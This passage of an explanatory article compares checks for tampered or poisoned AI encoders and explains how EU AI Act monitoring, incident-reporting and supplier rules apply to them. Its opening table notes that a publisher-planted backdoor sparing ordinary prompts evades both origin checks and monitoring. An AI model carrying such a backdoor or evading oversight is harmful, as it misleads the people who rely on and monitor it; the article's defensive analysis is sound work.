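| What happened | Origin check | Monitoring for collateral damage |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider replaced the file on a download site | Detects it | May detect it, if ordinary prompts suffer |
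| The publisher unknowingly trained on poisoned data | Misses it | May detect it |
| Honest retraining damaged a style | Misses it | Detects it if the panel covers that style |
| The publisher planted a backdoor that spares ordinary prompts | Misses it | Misses it |

Most companies should check the encoder's origin first, because the check takes seconds and needs no panel, threshold or judge. If a replaced file does no collateral damage, only the origin check can catch it before users are exposed. Monitoring is worth adding when many people depend on the encoder, its publisher updates it often, or nobody can vouch for the publisher. Monitoring would also find honest mistakes, which may be more common than attacks.

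### What the law requires

The monitoring and reporting rules in the EU's AI Act apply to what it calls high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or as a safety component of a medical device. Article 72 requires the provider, the company that develops such a system or sells it under its own name, to monitor it throughout its life. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities. In the version reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, the provider must report as soon as it establishes a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it learns of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

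Article 73 also sensibly requires a provider to inform the authorities before changing a system in a way that could affect later investigation of the cause of an incident. A provider that replaced a suspect encoder without keeping a copy could easily break this rule.

The EU's amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems, according to the law firm Cooley.

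| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Monitoring and incident reporting (Articles 72 and 73) | 2 August 2026 |
| Commission's guidance and template for monitoring plans | Due by 2 September 2027 |
| High-risk rules for uses such as hiring, education and credit | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Compliance for high-risk systems meant for public authorities and already in use | 2 August 2030 |

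The amending text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, doesn't postpone Articles 72 and 73, and Digital Policy Alert lists them as in force since 2 August 2026. But the text does postpone the rules that define a high-risk system. Until those apply, it is unclear which companies the monitoring duty covers, so the duty probably has little effect before December 2027. The technical standards are also late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that only one, on quality management, had appeared by then.

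Most systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. It isn't obvious whether replacing an encoder would count as a significant change. If it did, a provider might hesitate to replace a faulty encoder, because doing so would bring the whole system under the new rules.

None of these duties applies directly to an encoder. An image generator for posters isn't normally a high-risk system, and a colour picture of a cat isn't a serious incident. A hospital's diagnostic tool could be covered by them, however. If a damaged encoder led the tool to retrieve the wrong X-rays and a patient came to serious harm, the tool's provider would have to report it, since Article 73 also covers harm that a system causes indirectly. The report would be about the tool, so other products with the same encoder would benefit only if the provider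 or the authorities traced the fault to the encoder.

The Act's separate rules for general-purpose AI models probably don't help either. The Commission's guidelines use the ability to generate text, speech, images or video as a criterion for which models count, and an encoder lacks that ability.

Article 25(4) comes closest to imposing a duty on the encoder's supplier. In the Act as adopted in 2024, a company that supplies a component for a high-risk system must agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The 2026 amendments made breaches punishable by fines, although the paragraph is among the postponed rules. It could require a supplier to disclose an encoder's parent, later training and known faults. But it exempts components released to the public under a free and open-source licence, unless they are general-purpose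 models. Many of the encoders that developers download from model-sharing sites would be exempt.
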